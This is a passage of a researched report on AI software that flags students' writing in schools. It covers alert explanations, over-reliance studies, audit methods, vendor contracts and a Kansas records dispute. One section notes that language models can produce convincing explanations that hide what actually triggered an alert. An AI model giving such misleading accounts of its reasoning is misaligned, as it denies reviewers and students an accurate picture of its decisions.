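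Researchers call the smallest change that would have prevented the flag a counterfactual explanation. Here it shows that the software would not have flagged the scene if it had been set somewhere other than a school. The assistant principal can then ask whether the setting is good evidence. In a story by a 14-year-old it probably isn't, because school is the place a 14-year-old knows best. But giving Marcus a sword might also have prevented the flag, and so might typing "Chapter Two" above the scene. The software has to pick one of many such changes, and its choice can make a single word look more important than it was.

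Only the school's record bears directly on how likely the alert is to be right. It shows one real concern in 40 alerts, or 2.5%. Under the invented figures used earlier to compare responses, a short talk with the student is worthwhile if the chance of a real concern is above about 1.2%, and sending the police straight away only if it is above about 31%, so this record supports a talk and nothing harsher. The 2.5% is a rough estimate, because with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 13%, and staff may have wrongly dismissed some of the other 39.

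The surrounding text helps most in judging whether there is any danger. It shows whether the teacher asked for a thriller and whether Marcus's targets have the same names as the student's classmates. It can't show why the software flagged the scene, so a faulty model could go on making the same mistake. A student can also put a real plan into a story. And an administrator who reads all four pages is going through the private imagination of someone who has probably done nothing wrong. The English teacher was going to read the story anyway, so having the teacher check it would intrude much less on the student.

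### Rules that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that when the stakes are high, developers should build models whose rules people can read instead of trying to explain complex ones. One such model uses only three rules to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and is widely used in American courts.

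The usual alternative is to keep the complex model and build a second, simpler one that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. The second model can also match the original's output while relying on different factors. Criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a second model could reproduce a score by using race even if the original never did. In Rudin's view, ProPublica made this mistake when it built a model of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that different methods of explanation can also contradict each other about the same decision.

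Another of Rudin's arguments applies closely to schools. The assistant principal knows that the story was an assignment and should discount the alert heavily, but only if the model hasn't already lowered the score for that reason. With a readable rule, the reviewer could check this at a glance, but with an opaque model the reviewer has to guess.

The argument is harder to apply to students' writing. Rudin's claim that simple models usually do as well as complex ones is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of arrests, whereas a student's story is raw text. The readable models that schools have used on text are keyword lists, which made mistakes such as flagging a page about pig food. Schools may therefore have to trade off accuracy against readability, even if courts don't.

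Imperfect explanations can also be good enough for finding faults. Rudin describes a medical model that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. By Rudin's own account, even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. Likewise, if the highlights on a hundred school alerts repeatedly marked the word "gym", the vendor would learn something useful about its model, even though no single highlight could be trusted.

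A points system might be a workable compromise for schools. The software could add points if a text names a real person, gives a date or mentions a weapon the writer can get hold of, and subtract points if the text belongs to an assignment. The software would probably still need a complex model to decide whether "Marcus" is a real person, so staff could not fully see how it made that judgment. But the reviewer could check each judgment against the text or the class list, and would know how many points it added or subtracted.

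Nobody can say how accurate such a system would be until someone builds it. Rudin proposes that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how well readable models perform the same task. A district could ask for that comparison before it signs a contract.

### Experiments with wrong advice

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps them accept correct alerts and reject false ones. In most experiments, explanations have mainly made people agree with the software more.

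Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations make people more accurate when they work with an AI. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the answer did not help, and accuracy was 88%. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, highlights or written reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

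The book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes on that task. The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but they didn't make people better at spotting wrong advice. With a written explanation, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9% without one. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, down from 40.0%, a change small enough to be chance.

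Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This made them follow correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The effect came from cases where the two verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more reliable in those cases. School staff may react in the same way to an alert that both the software and a vendor's reviewer have approved. Agreement probably does add some evidence there, but how much depends on how carefully the reviewer looked.

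More agreement improves results when the advice is usually right, but school alerts are often wrong. Staff in Lawrence thought about one alert in three raised a real issue. If people reacted to such alerts as they did to the car advice, 50% of their decisions would be correct with or without explanations. Showing the separate verdicts would lower the share of correct decisions from 51% to 49%. In practice, people would probably become warier of a system that was wrong so often.

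The most striking failure comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analyzed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates so they could replace it. The AI was right 75% of the time. The figures below cover only the questions it got wrong.

| What people saw | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
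| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI advice with a simple explanation | 8% | 64% |
| AI advice, in a design that made them think first | 27% | 48% |

The designs in the last row made people stop and think, for instance by making them wait for the AI's suggestion. This helped a lot, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did far worse than people without AI. Over all the questions, both groups with AI did better than people without it (about 56% correct instead of 42%), because the advice was usually right. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A district that asks staff whether they like the explanations in their alerts may therefore choose the wrong design.

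### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes if they make those mistakes easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze, and a wrong route passed through a wall. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit, but in small and medium mazes the route made no difference.

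The researchers attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. Tracing a drawn route takes much less work than solving the maze when the maze is huge, but only a little less when it is small. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check than a drawn route and did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

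Highlighting three words in a two-sentence excerpt from the short story saves almost no effort. Highlighting them in the full four pages saves more, but the highlights contain nothing like the wall, which would expose a mistake. "Rifle" looks just as alarming whether the rifle is real or made up. A statement like "this text names a student at the school" is more like the drawn route, because the assistant principal can check the class list and see at once if it is wrong.

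Seeing the original evidence may help a reviewer more than any explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation they saw made no detectable difference. They said they relied on the underlying documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else.

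The documents were in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time. An alert should therefore include the story instead of a link to it. Adding a summary could make reviewers less likely to read the story. Of the people who got no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. Skipping documents may be an efficient use of time if the explanation is sound, but a reviewer can't know whether it is without reading the story.

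*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar results from Kim and colleagues, who studied answers from language models. Explanations made people rely on the answers more, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. If the same is true of alerts, a well-explained alert could discourage a counselor from asking the student anything, even though the student's answer might be the best evidence available.

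### Reasons written by a language model

A vendor that uses a large language model could have it write a reason for every alert, such as "the text describes a weapon at a school and a deadline". This would be much easier to read than highlighted words. But because the model generates the reason too, it might not mention what actually triggered the alert.

A language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to produce both the verdicts on the cars and the explanations, including explanations for the wrong verdicts. They also cite research finding that models given both pictures and text often answer mainly from the text and largely ignore the picture. If such a model flagged a student's photograph because of its caption, it might still explain the flag with a convincing description of something in the photograph.

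Telling a model to describe the real cause doesn't always work either. Warren and colleagues had a language model explain which passages had most affected its certainty. They had to edit some of the explanations by hand because these didn't discuss the passages or the certainty as instructed.

A tester can check a stated reason by changing one thing in the text at a time. Suppose the story triggers an alert for "weapon at a school" when Marcus speaks in African American English, but no alert when he speaks in standard English. The stated reason is incomplete, because the dialect also affected the result. The dialect experiment described earlier makes this a realistic worry. An assistant principal who sees only one version of the story can't tell that this has happened.

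### Asking the student

None of this shows what the student meant. One product, Alongside, asks the student. It is a wellness app with a chatbot for grades 4 to 12, and about 200 schools in 19 states use it. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the company, describe in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* how the app handles danger.

A machine-learning system scans everything students type into the app. If it detects possible self-harm, violence or abuse, the chatbot tells the student that it is worried about their safety and asks whether it has understood correctly. A student who answers yes picks a description of the problem and answers questions about its severity. The chatbot then gives the student a crisis hotline number and helps them write a safety plan, while the school gets an email and a text message. If the student answers no, a member of Alongside's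 clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm.

This gives staff information that no explanation of the model could provide, and it treats the student as someone worth listening to. The student also learns what the school will see. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a safety assessment that included Alongside, found that the app told the student what it would share with the counselor and let the student add a message.

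But young people often hide distress, which is why the review of denials matters so much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chatbot asks 100 students, 20 of whom are in danger. Half of those 20 admit it, and four of the 80 safe students also say yes. Of the 14 students who say yes, 10 are in danger, or 71%. Of the 86 who say no, another 10 are in danger, or 12%. The answer is very informative, yet an app that closed the case after a "no" would miss half of the students it had correctly flagged.

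Wysa, a consumer app that Common Sense Media also tested, has no such safeguard. When a tester who had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm chose "You misunderstood", the app accepted the answer and moved on. Common Sense Media points out that clinicians don't accept a single denial from someone who has just said something suicidal, and that a 13-year-old may deny it for protection or to test the listener. Alongside's procedure is much better, but 24 hours is a long time if the danger is immediate, and the clinical reviewer has only the chat to judge from.

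Asking can't help if the software flags nothing or rates the danger too low. In Common Sense Media's tests, Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", and a counselor could easily have missed it on the dashboard. Alongside also had trouble recognizing signs of eating disorders, according to Education Week (2026). The article reported that the company was taking the recommendations seriously. Alongside did well in simulated crises, when a real person contacted the guardian and the school within 15 minutes. The testers used only three accounts, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

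Document scanners could copy the idea, but it fits them less well. A student who uses Alongside has chosen to talk about their problems, while the student who wrote the short story was doing homework. A pop-up asking whether the writer is dangerous would be alarming, and it would appear on many harmless assignments. A student who was planning an attack would have every reason to say no, and the question would also warn them. It would probably be better for the English teacher to ask about the story in person, since the teacher can ask follow-up questions.

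### Trade secrets and evasion

Vendors have reason to keep their methods secret, because competitors could copy them and students could learn to avoid detection. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold information from the people who have to act on alerts.

| Who | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who handle alerts | The flagged passage in context, what the score means, the school's record of similar alerts | The model's code and the full keyword list |
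| Auditors | The ability to run their own test passages, the thresholds, the instructions given to labellers | Students' names |
| The public | What the system scans, which dangers it looks for, how often it is wrong, who receives alerts | Keyword lists, thresholds and the model itself |

The school's record of past alerts consists of what its own staff found and doesn't show how the model works. A competitor could learn little from it except how well the product performs. A vendor might prefer to hide that too, but a school should not treat poor performance as a trade secret. Auditors need to see more, and they can sign a confidentiality agreement.

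The commercial worry is more serious for readable models, because anyone who can read a simple rule can copy it. Rudin acknowledges that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that everyone may then use. This might appeal to universities and foundations, but it would suit school software less well, because slang changes constantly and someone has to keep updating the model.

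Rudin's answer to the evasion argument doesn't work well for schools. Rudin argues that if a system measures the right thing, people can game it only by improving, just as someone who raises their credit score should become a better borrower. But flagging systems measure words, and a student can easily write "sword" instead of "rifle" without becoming any safer.

How much evasion matters depends on the student. Many students in distress aren't trying to hide from the software. The worried student in Temple, Texas, for example, typed bad words on purpose to get an adult's attention. A student who plans to hurt others has a much stronger motive to hide, but could already avoid most systems by using a personal phone. Publishing the word list would make evasion somewhat easier for students without a phone.

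The five kinds of information also differ in how much they would help someone evade the system. The surrounding text and the school's record would hardly help, and the trigger words would help a little, especially if staff repeated them to students. But a student who learned the smallest change that would have prevented the flag would know almost exactly how to avoid the next one. That information is also of limited use to an assistant principal judging one story, whereas an auditor could collect hundreds of such changes and find which words the model relies on too heavily. Vendors could reasonably leave it out of alerts and give it only to auditors.

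## How a flagging system can be audited

An audit is a planned test of how often a system is wrong, for whom, and why. Two of the most detailed outside checks of school flagging software relied on public records requests, which mainly showed what the software had flagged. A district can go further by following up on its students, setting up test accounts and looking at activity that produced no alert.

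### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation got from 27 districts

For their study of GoGuardian, Maass and colleagues used a database of government purchases to pick 27 districts that had contracts with the company. They wanted a mix of sizes and regions, and a comparison between California and states such as Florida and Texas that had new limits on LGBTQ and race-related content. They asked each district for its lists of blocked and allowed sites and for every alert from 2020 to 2022.

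Fewer than a third of the districts supplied the data. Eight sent usable records and two more partial ones. The others did not answer, refused on privacy or security grounds, or said they did not use the web monitoring feature. Most of the records went back only five months, and GoGuardian's software seemed unable to export more than 10,000 entries at a time, so some lists were incomplete.

In six days in March 2023, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 website visits in Imperial Unified, a California district of about 4,400 students, or about two visits per student. More than 1,000 were searches for video games that the school's filter had not yet blocked, and about 2,000 were visits to pages hosting such games. The software also flagged 44 visits to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Just over 100 searches were about drugs, including some about the dangers of marijuana, and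 the only direct reference to suicide was the title of a rap song.

A list this long is a poor way to find a student in trouble, though GoGuardian could reply that teachers want to know who is playing games in class.

In March 2023, the researchers also asked the vendor, GoGuardian, why its list included words like "lesbian". A representative said the company had removed LGBTQ terms and terms in other languages a few months earlier. To test this claim, the researchers asked the same eight districts for newer records, but only three sent full data this time. Of the others, two had stopped using GoGuardian, two had deleted the web addresses, and one sent a file in which the addresses were illegible.

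The new records partly supported the company. Flags for foreign slang had mostly disappeared, but most of the keywords were the same as before, and pages on LGBTQ subjects still triggered the flags described earlier. The comparison was rough because students were visiting different pages in 2023. A better test would run the same pages through the old and new keyword lists, but only GoGuardian could do that.

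The study has much less evidence on Beacon. Union County in Florida sent a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, and Alvord in Texas sent one. Most of Union County's came from searches that were plainly about suicide. Alvord's came from the search "drive to die", which mostly brings up games about driving through a zombie apocalypse. Beacon looks far more accurate than the keyword list on this evidence, but the sample is tiny and the researchers didn't know what had happened to any of the students.

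One district sent what appeared to be its students' entire browsing history, flagged or not. An auditor could use such a file to calculate what share of visits the software flags and to search for dangerous activity it missed. But the district had not properly removed the students' email addresses. The foundation alerted the district, which redacted the file again.

### The documents released in Vancouver, Washington

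A worse leak happened in Vancouver, Washington, after reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district what kinds of content Gaggle was flagging. The district's reply included links to Gaggle's screenshots of student writing, and staff had not realized that anyone with a link could open the screenshots. The reporters got access to almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them, according to their account in The Hechinger Report and Fortune (2025).

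Students wrote about depression, addiction and eating disorders in the documents, which included poems, college essays and role-play with chatbots. The material Gaggle captured may have outed at least six students to school officials.

Gaggle had marked over 1,000 of the district's documents as possible signs of suicide and almost 800 as possible threats. The reporters judged many alerts serious and many others false alarms, such as an essay on the importance of consent, but they didn't publish a count of each. They could read what students had written, but they had no record of what staff found when following up on most alerts.

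In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent the district alerts about almost 2,200 students, or roughly one in ten. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, it was about one in four. One student flagged there was Bryn Foster, a sophomore who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. The rate may be higher because students at an arts school write more, write darker fiction, or have more problems. The district could start to separate these explanations by dividing each school's alerts by the number of items Gaggle scanned there and comparing what staff found at each.

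Gaggle now requires people to log in to a Gaggle account to open a screenshot more than 72 hours old. It says newer screenshots must stay open to anyone with the link because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night. A district that shares alerts with an outside auditor should therefore send copies with the names removed, and never the links.

### Recording what staff find

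A district's own audit should start with written definitions of what counts as a correct alert. If staff make up the categories as they go, one school's "nonissue" will be another school's "concern", and the totals will mean little. Four outcomes would probably be enough:

| Outcome | When staff should use it |
|---|---|
| Danger confirmed | The student, a parent or a clinician confirmed a plan, an attempt or a real threat |
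| Support needed | The student was struggling, but nobody found signs of immediate danger |
| No concern found | A trained person looked into it and found a harmless explanation |
| Unresolved | Nobody with suitable training assessed the student, or the facts stayed unclear |

The last category keeps a hurried dismissal from counting as a false alarm. Staff should record what they did about the alert in a separate column, since schools often act out of caution. They should also review each entry after a month or two in case they have learned more.

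According to GoGuardian, staff using Beacon can answer yes or no to whether its predicted category was accurate, and can mark a miscategorized alert as "No Risk". But a counselor might answer yes to "Active Planning" because the search looked like planning, even if the student turned out to be writing a crime story. The district needs to know both whether the category fit the search and whether the student was at risk, so it should keep its own record. In England, the Department for Education's standard, *Filtering and monitoring*, already tells schools to document what action they took on each incident and how it turned out.

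A random sample of a few hundred alerts is enough for a reasonable estimate of precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If a third of the sampled alerts are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 43% with 100 alerts, and from about 29% to 38% with 400.

### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

A second person should then judge a random sample of the same alerts without knowing the student's name, the category the software assigned or the first person's verdict. GoGuardian's *Investigate an alert* describes screenshots in Beacon from 15 minutes before and after an alert. The second person could use these once a colleague has covered up anything that identifies the student.

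Simple agreement between two readers can be misleading. Suppose each of them dismisses 90% of alerts. Even if they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 90% of alerts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A kappa that low would suggest that the definitions are too vague or that at least one reader needs more training.

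The second reader can judge whether an alert deserved a closer look, but not whether the student was in danger, because the evidence for that often comes from a conversation after the alert. It makes sense to include plenty of dismissed alerts in the sample, since a wrong dismissal can leave a student without help.

### Looking for the students who were never flagged

To measure missed cases, someone has to examine students or activity that produced no alert, but such cases are rare. In the earlier two-tool example, the better tool missed 10 of the roughly 9,760 students it did not flag, and the weaker one missed 30 of roughly 9,880. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged students would include, on average, about one missed case with the better tool and three with the weaker one.

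Much of the result would then depend on chance. The sample would contain no missed cases about 36% of the time with the better tool and about 5% of the time with the weaker one.

Even if a check of *n* unflagged students finds no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a district checked 1,000 unflagged students and found nobody in danger, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. Across the district, that still allows for nearly 30 missed students, about as many as the weaker tool missed.

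Checking a student here means a proper assessment, such as a conversation with a counselor. Reading students' files would be easier, but it would find only those who had left some sign in writing.

Sampling single messages is even less productive. By Gaggle's own figures, schools get alerts about roughly 36 of every million items scanned. If the software missed as many dangerous items as it reported, a reviewer would have to check about 28,000 items on average to find one that it missed.

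Better places to look for missed dangers include items that the software flagged but the vendor's reviewers dismissed, where real dangers should be much more common, and activity that scored just below the threshold, if the vendor will reveal the scores. A district can also take students it learned needed help from another source, such as a friend, a parent or a hospital, and check whether the software had flagged them beforehand. If it had flagged 12 of 30 such students, its recall among them would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%. This estimate is imprecise, but many districts could produce it without opening the files of anyone who wasn't already known to need help. The main weakness is that students who come to an adult's attention may differ from those who never do.

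### What sampling costs in privacy

An audit of unflagged students intrudes on people about whom the school has no particular worry. Someone would have to question all 1,000 students in the sample or read their private writing, though the software would be expected to have missed at most three who were in danger. That writing can be very personal, as the Vancouver documents show, and the foundation's experience shows that a district can easily leave names in a file.

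Some of this loss of privacy is avoidable. The district could tell families about the audit in advance and let them opt out, although the students who opted out might not be typical. It could replace names with codes and give the key to one person, who would use it only if a reader found signs that a student was in danger. The readers could work on a system that doesn't allow downloads, and the district could delete the sample once it had the totals.

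Even so, reading 1,000 students' files seems hard to justify for an estimate this rough. Most districts should probably begin with known cases and dismissed items, since reviewing those intrudes less on students' privacy for each missed case found.

### Planting test messages

Planted texts avoid the privacy problem, because nobody's real writing is involved. The district creates accounts for invented students, types messages that any counselor would want to see, and waits for the alerts. Since it knows the right answer for every message, it can count the misses directly. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, although for small numbers of tests the exact figure is slightly lower:

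| Messages tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits apply only to messages like the ones in the test. Adults writing test messages tend to produce clear, correctly spelled cries for help, but one student in the foundation's records searched for "how to sueside". Counselors could supply disguised versions of messages from past cases, and recent graduates could help with the slang. A hundred slight variations on one sentence should count as closer to one test than to a hundred.

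The district should also plant harmless messages, such as an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a complaint that practice "killed me". Otherwise, software that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

Planted messages also test the people who respond. The district can time how long each alert takes to reach someone and how long that person takes to open it, including at night. A vendor that can't reach the school may ask the police to check on a child who doesn't exist, so a senior person at the vendor and the local police dispatcher should know which accounts are invented. The reviewers and school staff should know only that tests will happen at some point. Staff must treat every alert as real until they have looked up the account.

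Schools already test their web filters in a similar way. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, offers a program that repeatedly checks whether a school's filter is working and warns the school if it isn't. GoGuardian says its simulator shows administrators how its filter would treat a web address for a particular student. Both test whether software blocks a page. A simulator that showed whether a message would trigger a danger alert would make planted tests much easier, and safer because no alert would go out.

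### Pairs that differ in one respect

To test for bias, the district can plant pairs of messages that mean the same thing but differ in dialect or in a word about identity. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used about five million queries to audit five commercial services that score text for hate speech. They had black-box access, meaning they could send in text and read the result but could not see the model.

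The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that argued against hatred or reclaimed a slur, and they missed hateful messages written in coded language, especially about LGBTQ people. A school's flagging system could likewise flag a student for writing about being gay and miss one who writes "I gave my cousin my dog, I won't be needing him".

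Suppose a district plants 200 pairs of test passages, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English. The software treats both versions alike in 170 pairs. In the other 30, it flags only the African American English version 23 times and only the standard English version 7 times. If dialect made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 200 tries, so the district would have good evidence of bias. Speakers of the dialect should write the pairs, because the software may respond differently to a clumsy imitation than to the real dialect.

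Results are harder to interpret when the paired messages differ by an identity word. "I'm gay and nobody talks to me at lunch" and "I'm new and nobody talks to me at lunch" describe different situations, and a counselor might reasonably worry more about one of them. Pairs in which the identity word is irrelevant, such as a book report on a gay or a straight author, give clearer results.

Black-box tests work best when the auditor can see scores. If the software shows only whether it raised an alert, writing in a dialect could raise every score by 0.1 without changing the outcome for texts far from the threshold. Outsiders can sometimes examine the model itself. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered an exam-proctoring program installed on students' computers and found that it used a freely available face recognition model. When they tested that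 model on photographs, its accuracy varied worryingly by race. But they did not probe the companies' servers, to avoid legal and ethical problems, so this approach can't be used on a model that runs only on a vendor's server.

Paired texts show how the software treats wording, but not which students get more false alarms in practice. The district should therefore also compare false-alarm rates between groups, using the outcomes its staff recorded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yearly rates of 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 safe students in each group.

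### Running a new tool silently

Before a district relies on a new tool, it can run the tool without sending alerts to the staff who would normally respond. One trained person reads the alerts instead, acts on any that look urgent, and records how the tool would have changed staff workload. If the old system keeps running, the district can also compare what the two systems flag.

A short trial reveals little about recall. In eight weeks of a 36-week school year, the more sensitive tool in the earlier example would send about 53 alerts, and about nine would be correct. That is enough alerts to notice that many are false, but too few correct ones to tell whether another tool finds more students in danger.

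During a silent trial, staff should not act on routine alerts, but students should still know about the trial. When Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted Gaggle in 2021, most staff said in surveys that they found it helpful. But according to The Hechinger Report, a teacher had promised a student confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to what the student had disclosed. A classmate, Glenn Thompson, said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. A survey of staff would not have revealed this problem or measured Gaggle's accuracy. In 2023, the school board voted to stop using Gaggle.

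### Testing again after an update

An audit describes the software as it was on the day of the test. GoGuardian's current terms let it install updates without advance notice, although it promises to tell schools about material changes. Maass and colleagues learned of the revised keyword list only because they asked. Even in the market Hartmann and colleagues studied, three of five providers didn't disclose the date of their model.

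A district can detect changes in the software by running the same set of planted messages through it every month. If the software catches 95 of 100 messages in September and 80 of the same 100 in October, something has changed, even if the vendor has not announced an update. The district should also hold back some messages for later tests, in case the vendor adjusts its model to catch the familiar ones.

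English guidance is more demanding about repeat checks than about accuracy. The Department for Education wants schools to review their monitoring every year and after major software updates, and to log who checked what. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026) adds that the system should log every change to its settings, so that nobody can alter it alone. It also says schools should know how to report false alarms and missed cases to the provider. American districts could adopt these sensible practices at little cost. But a school that followed them all might still not know its system's precision, because most of the checks establish only that the software is switched on and set up properly.

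### What the contract has to allow

Some of these tests might break the district's contract. GoGuardian's *Liminex Products Terms of Service and End User License Agreement* (2026) forbids schools to use a product for "monitoring its availability, performance, or functionality" or for benchmarking without written permission. It also forbids them to give access to anyone except authorized users or to download data with automated tools. Unauthorized use ends the school's right to use any of the company's products.

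The clause may be aimed mainly at competitors, since it also mentions "other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and it would be strange for GoGuardian to punish a school for checking that its suicide alerts work. But a district's lawyer would probably want written permission before anyone planted a message. Such clauses also appear outside school safety. For example, WestEd's *MSIP Terms of Service* (2026) ban "unauthorized benchmarking or performance testing".

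In the same agreement, GoGuardian states that it does not promise its products will detect suicide or violence, and the school gives up any claim against the company over a student's death or injury. A vendor that does not guarantee its products' performance has a weak case for stopping customers from measuring that performance.

A district that wants to audit its system should ask for these terms before it signs:

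- permission for the district, and an auditor of its choice, to test with invented accounts and to publish the results
- the score, threshold and model version for every alert, in a file the district can export
- notice before the vendor changes the model, keyword list or threshold
- a random sample of the items that the vendor's reviewers dismissed, kept long enough for someone to check them
- a deadline for the vendor to answer reports of false alarms and missed cases

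A small district has little power to insist on any of this, but it may not have to bargain alone. A contract published by the Kentucky Department of Education shows that the state has a master agreement with GoGuardian until December 2030. New Lebanon Central School District's *GoGuardian Ed Law 2 D* shows that New York districts can license GoGuardian through regional cooperatives under shared terms. A state or cooperative could negotiate the right to test for all its members at once.

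### What a teacher, a district and an auditor can each establish

A teacher with permission and a test account can prove that the software makes a particular mistake with a single example, such as a harmless poem that triggers an alert. The test account is necessary because a test run from a real student's account could end up on that student's record. Teachers and students are well placed to find mistakes because they know the assignments and the slang, and Burgess and colleagues note that students have run their own small experiments on proctoring software. But a teacher can't establish how common a mistake is. Software that catches all ten planted messages could still miss a quarter of such messages overall, and people tend to report the failures that surprised them.

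A single district can measure a flagging system's precision, the workload it creates and how quickly staff respond, and it can test the software with planted messages. It can't measure recall well, even with unlimited effort, because too few students are in danger each year. If there were 50 such students, the district knew who all of them were, and the software had flagged 80% of them, the recall estimate would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

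Ten such districts together would have 500 students in danger, which would cut that margin to about 3.5 points. They could also compare groups that are too small to study in one district, and share the work of writing test messages. To combine their results, they would have to define danger the same way and record which software version each was running.

An independent auditor with the vendor's cooperation could run thousands of texts through the model, see the scores, and give competing products the same test. The auditor could also read the instructions given to the people who labelled the training examples. Maass and colleagues want GoGuardian to allow regular audits of this kind and to publish the results. Publication matters because a vendor that can choose which audits to release will release the flattering ones. The auditor would still depend on the districts to learn what happened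 to the students, since access to the model cannot show that.

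## Who has the right to see the records and the model

A vendor or district can usually refuse an audit unless a law gives somebody a right of access. Several laws do, but legislators wrote most of them before schools bought flagging systems. These laws give access to some of the records, but hardly any give access to the model.

### Public records in Lawrence, Kansas

State public records laws let people ask a school district for documents it holds. Students in Lawrence, where Gaggle had removed photographs from the accounts of a whole class, found that this process can be slow.

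On August 1, 2025, nine current and former students of the city's two high schools sued the district in federal court. They argued that scanning students' files without suspecting anyone in particular was an illegal search, and that seizing student journalists' work violated their freedom of speech. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning, but the students say the district never honored the agreement. The students also accused the principal, Quentin Rials, of forbidding the school newspaper to cover the lawsuit. The district had rescinded the ban by August 19, according to The Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025), and Rials later said the paper could report on whatever it liked.

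In late October, the district asked the court to dismiss many of the claims because it had stopped using Gaggle. It didn't mention that it had started using ManagedMethods, which scans the same Google accounts. The school board had not voted on the new product because its $14,700 price was below the $20,000 at which purchases need board approval, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The student newspaper's *USD 497 ceases Gaggle use amid ongoing federal lawsuit* (2025) found that the only public trace of the switch was a $14,790 payment in the district's October voucher.

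On October 30, two student journalists requested contracts, invoices, policies, internal communications and records of how the district had configured the software. Kansas law gives an agency three business days to hand over the records, explain the delay and say when it will provide them, or refuse and cite the law that allows the refusal. The district replied that it was reviewing the requests and then sent nothing for three months.

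On January 30, 2026, the district supplied some payment records and quoted $12,815 for the rest, including lawyers' time at $200 an hour, according to a timeline in The Budget (2026). A former adviser to the paper could not recall the district charging students for a request in 15 years. The district also said it had no document matching the request for its contract with ManagedMethods, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students suing the school district over Gaggle seek court order*. The district may have accepted the company's standard terms online, in which case nobody had negotiated a right to test the software.

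The district also quoted professional reporters at The Lawrence Times nearly $13,000 for a similar request, and nearly $1,500 after the paper narrowed it.

### The rulings of 2026

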